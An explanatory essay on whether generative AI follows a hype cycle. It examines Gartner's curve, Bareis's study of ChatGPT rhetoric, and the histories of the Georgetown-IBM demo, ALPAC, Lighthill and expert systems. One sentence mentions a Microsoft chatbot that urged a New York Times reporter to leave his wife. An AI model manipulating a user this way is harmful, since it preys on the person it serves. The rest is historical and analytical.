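# Is generative AI a hype cycle like earlier waves of AI and crypto, and how can one tell a lasting capability from an overclaim?

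## What would it mean for generative AI to be a hype cycle?

Generative AI refers to computer systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request. Most of them are large neural networks, which are programs with a great many adjustable numbers. Engineers tune these numbers by running the program on a very large collection of examples and adjusting them slightly after each error. Older AI mostly sorted or scored existing data. A bank's fraud filter, for instance, takes in a payment and returns the probability that it is fraudulent. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Truong, 2025) also distinguishes systems that classify or predict from existing data from generative ones, which create something new in response to a user's instruction, or prompt. The result can be an analyst's report, a building plan or program code.

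Most of the argument about hype concerns large language models, the kind of generative AI behind ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the network until it gives a high probability to the token that actually came next. To write, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". Further training, on sample answers and on ratings of the model's own attempts, turns this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Nothing in the procedure guarantees truth, and a model can produce false statements, which engineers call hallucinations, as fluently as true ones. How often this happens depends on the model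 and the task, so it has to be measured.

Researchers had built large language models before 2022, but few people outside the field noticed them until OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It had added 100 million users by February 2023, according to *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how the chatbot attracted so much hype. Sceptics have since called the boom hype, which is too broad a term, and predicted that it will end as crypto's did, or in an "AI winter" of reduced funding and interest, as earlier AI booms did.

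### Three questions in one word

Critics who call generative AI hype may be making any of three claims. Some say the systems fail at the tasks their makers advertise. Others accept that the systems do those tasks but doubt that the results are worth the cost. Others have no objection to the technology but think investors have paid too much for the companies.

An imaginary case shows how a program can work without saving every buyer money or justifying its maker's valuation. Suppose a program summarises insurance claims and gets 95 in 100 right, so it works, at least on those claims. One insurer must pay a clerk to check every summary against the file for errors, so it saves nothing by buying the program. A second insurer uses the summaries only to decide which department sees a claim first, where a mistake does little harm, and saves a day's work every week. If investors valued the program's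 maker as though every insurer in the country would buy it, and only a third do, the shareholders lose most of their money, even though the program is as accurate as before and the second insurer still uses it.

Each question needs its own evidence. Testing a model on a stated task helps answer the first, and looking at the organisations that use the systems helps answer the second. A survey by Gartner, the research and advisory firm that invented the hype cycle, found that only 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. This is only weak evidence about what the models can do. The question of pricing depends on future earnings. Gartner (2026) calculated that the owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in cumulative revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return on the capital invested.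 The owners could miss that figure even if the models passed every test.

Commentary often moves from one question to another without separating them. Within a few sentences in August 2024, Fortune (2024) covered chatbots that give wrong answers, large companies that would not put the systems into production, the S&P 500's biggest selloff in two years, and a growing sense that the bubble had begun to deflate. Each observation was reasonable that week, but a one-day fall in stock prices is not evidence of how accurate chatbots are, and the mistakes they made in 2024 do not determine what their makers will earn in 2030.

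### Gartner's curve

Gartner introduced the hype cycle in 1995, as Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, recount. The firm now draws more than 130 of these charts every year, covering over 1,900 innovations, according to Gartner's *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI*. All of them use the same curve, with five stages:

1. **Innovation Trigger:** a new technology appears and draws early interest, before anyone quite knows what it is for.
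2. **Peak of Inflated Expectations:** use grows, but there is more hype than proof.
3. **Trough of Disillusionment:** the excitement wears off, and early adopters report poor performance and low returns.
4. **Slope of Enlightenment:** some users begin to see benefits, and others learn how to adapt the technology to their own work.
5. **Plateau of Productivity:** the technology goes mainstream.

Raskino, a Gartner analyst, told The Irish Times that the colleague who named the stages of the hype cycle was reading *The Lord of the Rings* at the time.

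The usual formal reading treats the curve as the sum of two simpler ones. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) describes a bell-shaped curve for expectations, laid over an S-shaped curve for the maturity of the technology. In symbols, the height of the hype curve at time t is

V(t) = H(t) + M(t).

A convenient model of excitement is the bell curve H(t) = h · exp(−(t − a)² / 2w²), which has height h and width w and peaks at time a. For maturity, one can use the logistic curve M(t) = m / (1 + exp(−k(t − b))), which rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off at m. Its midpoint is at time b, and k sets its steepness.

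In a worked example, excitement peaks at a height of 1 in year two, with a width of one year, and maturity levels off at 0.6, with its midpoint in year seven and k equal to 1. Their sum falls from 1 in year two to about 0.08 just before year five, then recovers to 0.57 by year ten. The trough appears because excitement fades before maturity rises much. If maturity reaches its midpoint in year three instead, the trough nearly vanishes, and the sum dips only to 0.53 before settling at 0.6. Since M rises throughout, a technology in the trough may, on this reading, be working better than it did at the peak.

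### Where Gartner has placed generative AI

Generative AI first appeared on Gartner's chart of emerging technologies in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). In 2023 it was at the peak of the hype cycle, and Gartner expected it to bring "transformational benefit" within two to five years, APMdigest reported. By August 2024 it had passed the peak.

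Gartner's 2025 chart for AI put generative AI in the "trough of disillusionment". BigDATAwire (2025) tied the placement to stalled projects, reporting that only 43% of organisations considered their data ready for AI and fewer than half had formal policies to track who was using the systems and who was accountable. These problems lie with the companies trying to use the models, so they are evidence about whether using the models is profitable, but very weak evidence about whether the models work.

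By 2026, generative AI no longer had a single position on Gartner's hype cycle, so any claim about where it stands has to specify which part. Gartner's generative AI chart that year assessed 30 technologies, none of which had reached the plateau, according to Chi-gyu Hwang of the Korean outlet Digital Today, citing The Register. Applications such as coding assistants, video generators and summarising tools were climbing the slope. In *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026), Gartner ranks large language models as the most mature technology on the chart and expects virtual assistants and other generative applications to reach the plateau soon. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have their own chart, which Gartner introduces in *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*.

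Gartner (2026) wrote on October 1 that concerns about generative AI had shifted from the capability of models to the reliability of applications and the return on investment. Of these two newer concerns, only reliability is partly about whether the systems work. On the same page, Gartner reports that 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents and more than 60% expect to do so within two years. It also predicts that companies will cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value and weak risk controls.

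### Do technologies follow the curve?

The hype cycle is a famous model, but the evidence for it is thin. *A simple interpretation*, the 2014 paper that sets out the two curves, found that researchers had had little success in verifying the cycle, although some had tried to measure hype from news coverage, publication counts and web searches. *Opinion formation dynamics* (2018) said the model's theoretical basis had barely been studied. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) is a critical review that looked for evidence of the pattern. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) cites that review for the criticism that the model is inaccurate and simplistic.

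In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), Michael Mullany, an investor at the venture capital firm Icon Ventures, compared two decades of hype cycle charts with what happened next. The predictions held up "not that well", according to Icon Ventures. *Worth Reading* (2020), a blog's short digest of the analysis, gives some of the reasons. Many technologies died, others made progress when nobody was paying attention, and some major ones went unnoticed even as they were becoming mainstream.

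In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024), The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies follow the full hype cycle, from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Many others spread without the excitement and despondency. It also estimated that six in ten of the technologies that fall into the trough of despondency never recover.

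By contrast, Kaivo-Oja (2020) analysed 151 emerging technologies and found that most passed through all five stages before wide acceptance, as Truong reports. Generative AI was not among the 151. This result is hard to reconcile with the figure of a fifth, but part of the gap may come from what each study counted. A sample of technologies that became widely accepted will contain few that failed along the way. Gartner's charts are also limited as data because they record where analysts placed a technology. If an analyst moves a technology from the peak to the trough because the trough is the next stage in the model, the charts will match the curve whatever the public thinks. Mullany's work is therefore a good test of Gartner's forecasts but a weaker test of whether actual expectations rise and fall as the curve predicts.

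The Economist's figure that six in ten technologies in the trough do not recover is a poor guide to generative AI. The figure is drawn from Gartner's charts, which have covered technologies as different as smart dust and the metaverse, so it provides little evidence about a product that gained 100 million users in its first months.

### Why the curve is hard to refute

Neither axis of the chart has a unit. Gartner describes the vertical axis as measuring expectations and the horizontal axis as relating them to "proven value" over time. Lee Rainie, who directed technology research at the Pew Research Center, said that the cycle is "not specifically based on data", though he added that Gartner's judgments often match those of other well-placed observers. The cycle also has no fixed length. According to Truong, some technologies take years to get from hype to productive use, and others may complete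 the cycle in months or even weeks.

The hype cycle is hard to disprove because its curve can fit very different outcomes. If interest in a technology collapses and returns, the technology has followed the curve. If interest collapses and stays down, the technology never left the trough, which Gartner allows. A speaker for the firm said this happens to some technologies because they become obsolete or fold into something else. If neither has happened yet, it is too early to tell. The formula has the same weakness. By choosing its six free numbers, one can draw a fad that never recovers (set m to zero), steady growth with no hype (set h to zero), or nearly anything in between.

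The same idea can also attract hype more than once. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen quote a 1996 article which warned that companies failing to invest in software agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". In a second article three years later, its author conceded that the expectations had been too high. Agents are now central to the industry's plans again. A defender of the hype-cycle curve can count this as one long cycle or as several, and no observation can settle which is correct.

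This looseness helps people with something to sell. David Gerard, a critic of crypto, observed that advocates of Bitcoin and blockchain regularly use the chart to excuse failure, saying that the slump is a passing phase and the "slope of enlightenment" is about to begin. Sceptics of AI can misuse it too, by treating a peak as proof of a coming collapse. Saying that "generative AI is in the trough" only describes a mood. To turn the curve into a claim that could fail, one would have to name the measure, the dates and the size of the fall in advance, as in "The share of firms paying for generative AI will drop by half within three years of its peak."

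### Promises that bring in money

Sociologists of expectations, who study how promises affect the people who hear them, argue that promises about a new technology help raise money and win attention long before anyone can check them. Journalists report the promise, rival firms spend to keep up, and governments draft policy for a future that may not come. *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes an economic argument that online news and the professional incentives of people who promote innovation drive overselling, which has contributed to record losses at start-ups.

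Bareis applied this approach to ChatGPT. He defines hype as a social dynamic that arises when people stage and circulate an emotionally charged promise of a gain in value that is "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible". The people who start it, whom he calls hypers, are indifferent to whether their claims are true and need not lie. He studied material from November 2022 to August 2024: the websites of six popular chatbots, including archived versions; public statements by 17 prominent technology figures, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton; and 86 New York Times articles, which he picked by hand from several hundred search results. He looked for recurring metaphors and storylines and found four.

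Bareis's first theme, "strategic ignorance", is that companies presented language models as sources of knowledge. ChatGPT's opening page, for example, invited users to "Ask me anything". "The weird and eerie" is the fascination with chatbots that seemed to go rogue, above all the Microsoft chatbot that urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. "The battle" is the story of an arms race among technology giants. The newspaper promoted this story more than the executives did, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told it that the word "race" sometimes worried him. The last theme, "crossing the line of the normal", covers both the religious tone of some promises and the warnings of catastrophe. One such warning was the 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, which none of the companies did.

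The study is a detailed and useful record of how people talked about ChatGPT. It cannot show how much of the attention each theme produced, since it uses one newspaper and a hand-picked sample and does not measure effects. It also compares ChatGPT with BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta released in August 2022 that gave wrong answers and flopped. Bareis says that ChatGPT had the same faults and credits its success to the interface, the timing and OpenAI's willingness to release it anyway. That may be right, but people may also have kept using ChatGPT because it did more for them, and a study of rhetoric cannot separate the two explanations.

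A further difficulty is that if hype is implausible by definition, nobody can call generative AI hype without first showing through tests that its promises are implausible. Bareis rests that part of his case on how the models are built. They predict sequences of words, so in his view their output is always fictional, and they were not designed to handle facts and logic. But how a system learned a task does not settle how well it performs it. Whether a warning was right also does not depend on how much attention it attracted.

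Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for the promises around artificial general intelligence (a system able to do any intellectual task that a person can). These promises are set so far in an undefined future that nobody can check them now, so they can go on attracting investment for longer than ordinary hype. He also draws on earlier work by van Lente and colleagues to argue that technologies with vague or general uses recover from disappointment more easily than narrow ones such as insulin, because their promoters can shift the promise to another use. Generative AI is very general, so when it disappoints at legal research, its sellers can point to programming. A claim about it can be checked only if it specifies the task, the success rate and the date.

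## What happened after earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI?

Artificial intelligence became a named field of research at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. People who expect generative AI to end in disappointment often point to the field's history over the next 35 years. American agencies funded computer translation of Russian but had largely given up by the late 1960s. The field then faced criticism and funding cuts in the 1970s. In the 1980s companies rushed to buy expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, but most buyers had lost interest by about 1990. Reports from the time survive, so one can check in each case whether funding ended because the systems failed, because they cost more than they saved, or for reasons largely unrelated to the technology.

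### Sixty Russian sentences

On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences spelled in Roman letters, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The New York Times put the story on its front page. *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins, 1994) reprints the article, in which the project's scholars expected quick, accurate and easy translation within a few years. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, told the Christian Science Monitor that machines might be translating important kinds of text in "five, perhaps three" years. But he said that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get out an English one.

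The Georgetown-IBM system had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, with word stems and endings counted separately. Each dictionary entry held one or two English equivalents and some code numbers. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, traces how the program handled a sentence about angles. The Russian stem "ugl-" can belong to the word for "coal" or the word for "angle". Its code made the program check the next item, the ending "-a", whose code selected "angle". The ending then triggered another rule, under which the program looked for a certain code in the item before it, found none, translated the ending as "of", and moved "of" in front of "angle". The program never looked further than the neighbouring item or chose between more than two translations.

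The team tailored the sentences and the dictionary to each other. Most of the sixty or so sentences came from organic chemistry and repeated a few patterns, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal" and "They obtain iron out of ore". About twenty covered other subjects, and these impressed the reporters most. All the sentences were plain statements, with no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. Paul Garvin, the linguist who devised the rules, later explained in *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment of 1954* (Garvin, 1967) that where the program lacked a rule for choosing the correct translation, the team put the one that suited the test sentence into the glossary.

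Hutchins does not call this a fraud. The program did generate the chemistry sentences from its rules, and with a bigger dictionary it could have translated more sentences of the same patterns. For the other sentences, the team had written dictionary entries just for the demonstration. The demonstration was therefore good evidence that a computer could apply translation rules, but it did not test text that the team had not picked. Dostert still estimated that about a hundred rules might be enough for scientific and technical literature in general, Chemical and Engineering News (1954) reported. When Georgetown won a large federal grant in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 coding scheme for a few months and then abandoned it.

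### What ALPAC counted

Ten years later, in 1964, the American agencies funding this research wanted to know what it had produced, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put government spending on machine translation and related work at about $20 million over the decade. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, argues that $12 million to $13 million is more accurate for translation research in the United States, since the total included conferences, a British project, ALPAC's own costs and probably a lot of computer equipment.

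ALPAC defined machine translation as going from foreign text to useful English with no human translator or editor, and concluded that nobody had achieved this for general scientific text. When Georgetown tried to produce usable output in 1962, it had to bring in editors, and the work then took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. ALPAC printed the output of four systems for the same Russian article on space biology. One system produced "cages of different fabrics" where the article meant cells of different tissues. Another printed several meanings for a single word, as in "showed/indicated/pointed". One would expect these errors from programs that look words up with almost no information about the subject.

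The committee also measured translation quality. John Carroll, a Harvard psychologist and committee member, compared six English translations of passages from a Russian book, three by people and three by machines. Eighteen students who knew no Russian each rated 144 sentences for intelligibility on a scale from 1 to 9, without knowing where any sentence came from. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant a reader could grasp the general idea, but only after considerable study. Eighteen people who read Russian ranked the translations similarly. Some machine sentences still scored higher than some human ones.

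Poor quality would not have mattered so much if the machines had been cheap enough. ALPAC estimated what an imaginary agency would pay each year to have 11 million words of Russian translated:

| Method | Quality, in ALPAC's judgment | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on the agency's staff | Good | $440,000 |
| Machine translation corrected by editors | Fair | $400,000 |
| Outside contractors | Fair to good | $350,000 |
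| Translators using computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Machine translation without editing | Unsatisfactory | $80,000 or more |

The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office, sent work to specialists who translated part-time at home. It had about 4,000 of them under contract and used about 300 in an average month, so there was no shortage of translators for machines to relieve. The figure for computer-made glossaries is the least certain in the table because ALPAC had no actual costs for that method and estimated it from reported savings in translators' time.

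Unedited output looks like a bargain until one counts the reader's time. ALPAC wrote the saving on every 1,000 words as

S = C_H − C_M − W · N · (T_M − T_H).

Here C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is a reader's hourly pay, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours each reader needs for the machine and human versions. Per 1,000 words, human translation cost $21.60 and machine translation cost $7.63. Readers were paid $10 an hour and needed 0.16 hours to read the machine translation and 0.08 hours to read the human one, so the formula becomes S = 13.97 − 0.80N. Machine translation saved $13.17 with one reader, but it lost money with 18 or more, and with 175 readers the loss was about $126.

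The figure of 175 came from an agency that routinely made that many copies, and ALPAC counted every copy as a reader, which must have exaggerated the loss. Typing in the Russian text also accounted for more than half of the machine's cost, $4.09 out of $7.63, an expense unrelated to translation that would disappear once publishers produced text electronically. But ALPAC was right to include the time people spend coping with bad output, because a buyer who compared only the two prices would have concluded that the machine cost about a third as much.

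ALPAC saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of a useful machine translation system, but it did not say that machine translation was impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. Pierce recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language by computer. ALPAC also praised the glossaries that West Germany's armed forces produced in Mannheim, where a computer printed the technical terms of each document in order, with their translations. Translators without the glossary needed 66% more time on average.

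The agencies acted on the ALPAC report's criticism more than on its recommendations. Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and made interest in machine translation almost shameful. Nelson (1967) found few American institutions still working on it. But the report's effect is overstated. The universities of Washington and Michigan had already ended their projects in 1962 and Harvard in 1964, and Georgetown had received no money since 1963. Other projects continued after the report, including one at the University of Texas that ran until 1975. Georgetown's system stayed in use at a European atomic research laboratory in Italy and at Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

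The 1954 demonstration also made a decade of real progress on a harder task look like decline. ALPAC printed some of the demonstration's sentences after the four newer samples and remarked that the old ones were more readable. Hutchins considers this a major flaw, because the early program only had to handle sentences its makers had chosen, while later programs had to handle whatever a Russian biologist had written.

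### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

The founders of AI had promised much more than translation. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the most distinguished of them, wrote that machines would be able to replace people in every function in organisations in much less than 25 years. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh quotes this forecast in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. In 1972, scientists wrote to the British mathematician James Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000.

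Lighthill was collecting opinions for a report to the Science Research Council, which funded British university research. According to John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, Brian Flowers, then head of the council, had asked Lighthill, an expert on fluid flow, to write it. Accounts of the motive differ. According to an introduction to the republished report, the aim was to get an unbiased view of the field at a time when researchers in Edinburgh were pressing for an expensive American computer. Haigh writes that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's Edinburgh laboratory. Lighthill called the result a highly personal view, formed in two months.

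The *Lighthill Report* (1973) approved of using computers to automate practical tasks and to model the brain. It objected to the work between these two areas, which Lighthill called building robots, although it included programs with no body that played games or solved puzzles. Supporters said this work held the field together, but Lighthill thought it had contributed little to either area. He wrote that no part of AI had produced discoveries with the major impact that researchers had promised. Speech recognition worked only for tiny vocabularies, and chess programs played at the level of experienced amateurs at an English county club.

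He mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. Suppose a program finds the shortest route for a delivery van by trying every order of stops. Three stops allow 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, ten allow about 3.6 million, and twenty allow about 2.4 billion billion. A computer that checks a million orders a second needs less than four seconds for ten stops, 15 days for fifteen, and about 77,000 years for twenty. Faster hardware barely helps, since a computer a thousand times faster could handle only seventeen stops in those 15 days instead of fifteen.

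Programmers avoid the explosion with heuristics, rules of thumb that let a program skip most of the possibilities. If the van always drives to the nearest address it has not yet visited, the program has to compare only 210 distances for twenty stops, though it may miss the shortest route. Lighthill noticed that the successful programs all relied on such human knowledge. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements because its makers had studied the chemistry in great detail. This dependence made him doubt that anyone would find general methods, since a program that relied on chemistry would be no use for chess.

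The most impressive counterexample was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his thesis at MIT. It conversed in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, stacked them on instruction, and asked for clarification when an instruction was ambiguous. Lighthill admired it but predicted that the method would not extend to a wider world. Winograd came to agree. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program was never robust, even with blocks.

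Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, argued in a reply that the council published with the report that Lighthill had defined the middle category unfairly. Sutherland saw it as basic research with its own clear aim, to find out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour, and he thought practical automation would suffer without it. This is a strong objection to a funding policy, since basic research often has uses that nobody planned, but it does not rebut the evidence that the programs were falling short.

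Lighthill's forecasts were only partly right. He said it was unrealistic to expect a general system that could learn and use a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century, and none had appeared by 2000. He declined to speculate about what might come after that. He also thought reading handwriting was completely out of reach for machines, but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read cheques.

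### Where the money went in the 1970s

The report contained no costed recommendations, but the introduction to the republished version describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the council that lasted almost a decade. Research continued on a smaller scale. The next attempt to start a major British effort came in 1982 and led to the AI part of Alvey, a government computing programme.

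In the United States, AI research depended on money from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which had given large sums to MIT and Stanford without competitive review or a demand for specific results. In 1973 Congress barred the agency, renamed DARPA to add the word "Defense", from funding work that had no direct relation to military needs. Haigh traces the law to worries during the Vietnam War that the military had too much influence over universities. Those worries applied to every field the agency funded, so AI laboratories would have had to justify their grants in military terms even if Lighthill had not written his report.

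Some of what researchers had built lasted. Lighthill himself praised the programming languages that came out of AI, which other programmers had taken up. These languages managed memory automatically, and some could back up and try another approach when one failed. The work on DENDRAL led directly to the next boom.

### Programs made of rules

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had led the DENDRAL project, concluded from it that if detailed knowledge made programs work, one could interview specialists and sell what they knew. His group built MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, and then removed the medical rules to leave a "shell" that could hold rules for any subject. Knowledge engineers questioned an expert, wrote down candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer could trace the rules that led to it and ask the expert what to change. Feigenbaum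 held that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a good professional.

The showpiece was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC's customers ordered machines as lists of parts, and someone had to turn each list into a complete system that the factory could build. The first version of XCON had 480 rules. To give an invented example in the same style, a rule might add a cabinet if the order includes a disk drive and no cabinet has room for it. Such a program keeps a description of the order in memory, finds a rule whose conditions match, carries it out, and updates the description. The new cabinet may then trigger a rule about cables or power. The cycle repeats until no rule applies. Because the rules determine the next step, the program does not have to try every possible layout, so it mostly avoids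 the combinatorial explosion.

XCON worked. According to Haigh, textbooks and magazines credited it with removing a long stage of review and testing and cutting delivery times by months. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. The figure comes from DEC itself, which was proud of the project, but the company kept paying for the system, which suggests the savings were real.

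Expert systems cost more to run than buyers had expected from building them. New products need new rules, and a new rule can change when the old ones apply, so somebody has to understand the whole collection. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its internal expert systems. Even at a generous $200,000 each, they would have cost less than $12 million a year, which DEC could easily afford out of savings of $40 million. At the same rate, a smaller firm with savings of $1 million could not have paid for six people. Companies that had bought the software to replace scarce experts had to hire maintenance staff who were even harder to find, at wages the boom had pushed up. Most failed to build the skills they needed, and the market shrank.

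Haigh compares this with relational databases, which store a company's records as linked tables. They came out of research laboratories at about the same time, start-ups with university connections sold them, and experts at first disputed whether they were practical. Database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world. Both technologies had a novel idea and enthusiastic investors, but their products differed in how well ordinary companies could use them.

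### The bust of the late 1980s

Governments had joined the expert systems boom out of fear of Japan. In 1982 Japan had begun its Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason and communicate with people in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that the United States would lose computing as it had lost television manufacturing, and called for a national programme on the scale of the space shuttle. DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, assuming that existing methods for expert systems, vision and language were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed faster computers. Self-driving military vehicles were to be one of the tests.

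Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, begun at about the same time, was more ambitious. Lenat wanted to write down common sense, and estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. He expected the program to learn the rest by reading. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, and a private company still develops and licenses it, but it never began to learn by itself.

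Some researchers saw trouble coming. At the field's annual American conference in 1984, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which, within five years, the military vehicles failed, Japan gave up, every start-up went out of business, funding disappeared and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He thought this unlikely, but said that some people called it the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

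At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle, and its leaders turned to high-performance computing for science and engineering, partly because of budget cuts under President Reagan. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 with experimental parallel computers that industry did not adopt. Two MIT spinoffs had sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations with special processors for Lisp, the main programming language of AI. Their market collapsed from about 1987, when cheaper general-purpose workstations could run Lisp well enough. The Lisp machines worked as advertised, but customers no longer had a reason to pay extra for them.

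DARPA's speech recognition work made good progress during the same programme, and a vehicle project the agency funded at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later self-driving research. The decision to cancel the initiative was a judgment on the whole programme, including its schedule and cost, so it is weak evidence about the individual methods.

Haigh calls the two decades that followed a slump. By 2010, mentions of artificial intelligence in Google's collection of English-language books had fallen to less than a third of their peak. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. But both measures track work labelled "AI", and people who worked on neural networks had moved to names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, much as McDermott had foreseen. The measures also mainly reflect the English-speaking world. In South Korea, AI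 publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

The standard account has two AI winters, one from 1974 to 1980 and one from 1987 to 1993. Haigh accepts the second, though he thinks it lasted longer, but denies that the first happened. His main evidence against the first is the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an American professional society. The group grew from 1,241 members in 1973, when Lighthill's report appeared, to 3,500 by mid-1978. By then one ACM member in eleven belonged to it.

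That is growth of about 23% a year during what should have been the worst years of the winter. Membership had grown by about 19% a year from 1969 to 1973, before the supposed winter, roughly doubling. Haigh also counted mentions of "artificial intelligence" in Google's books. They stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period usually described as a golden age, then rose steadily through the 1970s. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977, and American researchers founded an independent AI association in 1979.

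AI was not shrinking in the 1970s, though it may have grown only about as fast as computer science as a whole. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, an increase of about 20% a year. Haigh's comparison with the ACM is some evidence that AI grew faster than the field around it, since the ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

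A more serious problem is that membership measures interest, while the standard account is mostly about funding. Joining a society costs little, and many of SIGART's members worked in other fields and merely thought AI might be useful to them. Haigh concedes that the leading laboratories may have suffered. In a later column, he gives the example of Peter Hart, a researcher who moved into expert systems after ARPA's funding for a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute ended. Membership of an American society is also not evidence about Britain, where the loss of confidence is well documented.

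Both accounts can be right about the people they describe. A few famous laboratories, at MIT, Stanford and Edinburgh, lost funding that had been easy to get, and their researchers later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Meanwhile, a much larger group of researchers at many other universities kept growing. If a winter requires both funding and interest to fall across the field, the 1970s were not one, at least in the United States. Calling them a winter generalizes from those few laboratories to the whole field.

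### Why the money left

Earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI ended in slumps because the methods behind the promises did not scale. Dictionary codes that handled sixty sentences could not handle a journal article, and search that solved puzzles ran into the combinatorial explosion on practical problems. Popular histories usually blame exaggerated promises, but this is only part of the explanation, because promoters of other technologies exaggerated too. Haigh points out that forecasts from the same period about computer graphics, databases and communication by computer also sounded too optimistic, and that engineers eventually met and surpassed them.

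Haigh adds that AI was unusually vulnerable to its sponsors' decisions. It needed expensive computers, a handful of well-connected laboratories did most of the early work, and for decades it produced little that a business would buy. In the 1960s and 1970s, a few officials in Washington or London could decide the fate of a whole line of research, because it did not have thousands of paying customers to help it survive a bad report. Expert systems did have customers, so dependence on sponsors does not fully explain their collapse. Most of those customers also could not earn back what the systems cost.

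### Who pays now, and who uses it

*Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Haigh, Communications of the ACM, 2024) compares the AI of the late twentieth century with today's. The earlier work was mostly academic and funded by governments, and its systems followed rules written by people and rarely left the laboratory. Today's work is mostly commercial and funded by investors, and its systems train on masses of data and run throughout the products of the big technology companies. Haigh also lists similarities, including that both needed the fastest computers available and had only a loose connection to human thought. He calls the old AI "hugely hyped" and the new AI "spectacularly hyped".

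Haigh calls chatbots "engines of bullshit", so his judgment that neural networks exceeded expectations in one application after another during the 2010s carries some weight. His contrast with earlier AI slightly oversimplifies the 1980s, when XCON was in daily use and start-ups attracted a lot of private investment. But both use and private investment are much larger now. A funding agency can no longer end AI research by changing its policy, and people who already find a system useful have a reason to keep it running whatever its investors decide.

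Haigh expects private investors in generative AI to be disappointed even if it lives up to its promises, because investors in the most fashionable technologies usually are. Railways transformed the United States in the nineteenth century, but they ruined many of the Europeans who had financed too many of them. A similar crash in AI investment could cut research budgets as sharply as any government committee, even if the technology works.

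### What so few cases can predict

Three episodes, or two if Haigh is right about the 1970s, are too few to estimate the odds of a fourth. Even if every AI boom had only an even chance of ending in a slump, three in a row would do so one time in eight. The episodes were also not independent. Feigenbaum had been Simon's student, and the same defence agency that cut back in the 1970s returned to finance the boom of the 1980s. Historians also picked these episodes because they ended badly. Relational databases went through a similar period of bold claims and early doubts, but nobody includes them in a list of winters.

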